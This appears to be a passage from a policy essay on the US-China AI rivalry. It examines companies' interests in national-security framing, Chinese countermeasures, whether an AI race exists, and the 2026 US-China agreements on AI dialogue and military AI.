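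The entries for agencies and legislators are inferred from their positions, but there is more direct evidence about companies. Transformer reported that OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. It also cited a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman wanted billions of dollars in government funding, and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

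Defence companies also benefited. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large contracts. ChatGPT was released during the same period, so the military might have bought more AI anyway. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" that wins American AI firms their government's patronage.

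Critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, once gave OpenAI $30 million and funded RAND, which the article says helped shape Biden's policy.

It is less clear that the label has protected the leading companies from competition. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash still use Chinese models widely, so the warnings have hardly kept those models out of the American market. Anthropic's own warnings probably helped bring about the June order against it. Companies that promote a security argument can't control what officials do with it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act could give the leading companies more influence, because as introduced it ties penalties partly to their own terms of service.

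An interest is a reason to check a claim but does not show that the claim is false. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. A company that profits from alarm would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, a listener should put the probability at

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.39$$

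If the warning came from a neutral tester who raised a false alarm only 10% of the time, the probability would rise to about 79%. The company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence, but the warning still raises the probability slightly. Denials from Nvidia or DeepSeek should be given less weight for the same reason.

Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to national security, Anthropic to stop chip sales to China and Nvidia to allow them. Both companies have motives for their positions, so deciding which is right requires looking at what the chips do rather than at motives.

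### China's replies and the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off, even though neither wants to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits this description well, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how strong the other is.

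China has answered American measures with restrictions, threats and security warnings of its own:

- July 2025: China's internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denies.
- October 2025: China announces sweeping controls on rare earths, which it suspends the next month under a truce.
- November 2025: Reuters reports that Beijing has barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money.
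- July 2026: After an American threat of sanctions, China tells the United States to stop politicizing technology, as China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports.
- September 2026: China's commerce ministry threatens countermeasures if Washington punishes Chinese companies over distillation.

Some of this closely resembles American policy. Fear of a backdoor in an American chip is much like fear of one in a Chinese model, and equally hard to disprove. In September the ministry also accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The state-run Global Times presented Washington as "weaponizing" an ordinary commercial practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

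But the security label did not cause all of these responses. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, attributes the rare-earth controls to American tariffs. China had also wanted its own chip industry long before the dispute over AI, and barring foreign chips helps to build one. The regulator summoned Nvidia just after Washington had allowed H20 sales again, so Beijing also responds with suspicion when the United States eases restrictions. The September countermeasures were a conditional threat rather than retaliation.

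Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says a "snowball effect" is already under way and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead governments to automate nuclear decisions or lose control of AI. Nobody has observed these outcomes, but they would be bad enough to justify precautions even at a low probability.

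### Is there a race?

A security dilemma can draw two states into a race that neither wanted, so it matters whether the United States and China are already in one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that Americans largely invented the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him calling the story of a contest with China for world supremacy a fiction from the start that in important respects remains one. In his view, the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, many of whose leaders gain investment or lighter regulation by blaming China.

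Chinese policy partly supports his view. According to an article in Transformer, which draws on a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which suggests that it has not been racing consistently either.

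The claim that China and the United States are in an AI race is easiest to defend if it doesn't assume a single finish line. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have trained systems on American models' answers, and Chinese open models compete with American ones for customers. None of this depends on American executives' talk of a race. The absence of AGI from China's public plans is also weak evidence against a secret programme, since a government would leave such a programme out of them.

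Competition for customers, talent and military advantage is real. There is much less evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the claim that the winner would dominate the world is a prediction. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning would let a country completely dominate the losers, and argue that cooperation would bring most of the benefits with much less risk.

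In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for racing. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use the lead for safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. The second objection is more practical, because a government could answer it now by stating how much delay it would accept for safety.

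Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, as China may feel forced to join a race that it believes the United States is running. There is a little direct evidence of this from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Transformer reports the complaint through Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended. It illustrates how American policy might influence China's, though one conversation cannot show how Chinese policy changed.

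### What became of cooperation

The security label did not prevent the United States and China from agreeing to cooperate on AI in the autumn of 2026. Three American agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September. The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but in the same statement it offered constructive talks on AI. Less than three weeks later the two governments agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, ABC News reported. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In its own account, China added that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

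Fear may have helped bring the United States and China to talks on AI, much as Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Months earlier he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

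The agreement reached in Shenzhen is harder to assess because its scope is unclear. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also said the promise covered only "major" military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the broader version would clearly cover a drone choosing its target. Either version goes further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

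The United States tightened its chip rules the same week, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement. So far the two governments have competed and talked at the same time, which counts against the strongest claims about the label's effects. But talks alone prove little, and the two governments might have agreed on more without the accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they named an office on each side and listed the incidents it must report, the channel could be useful even while the two countries remain rivals.
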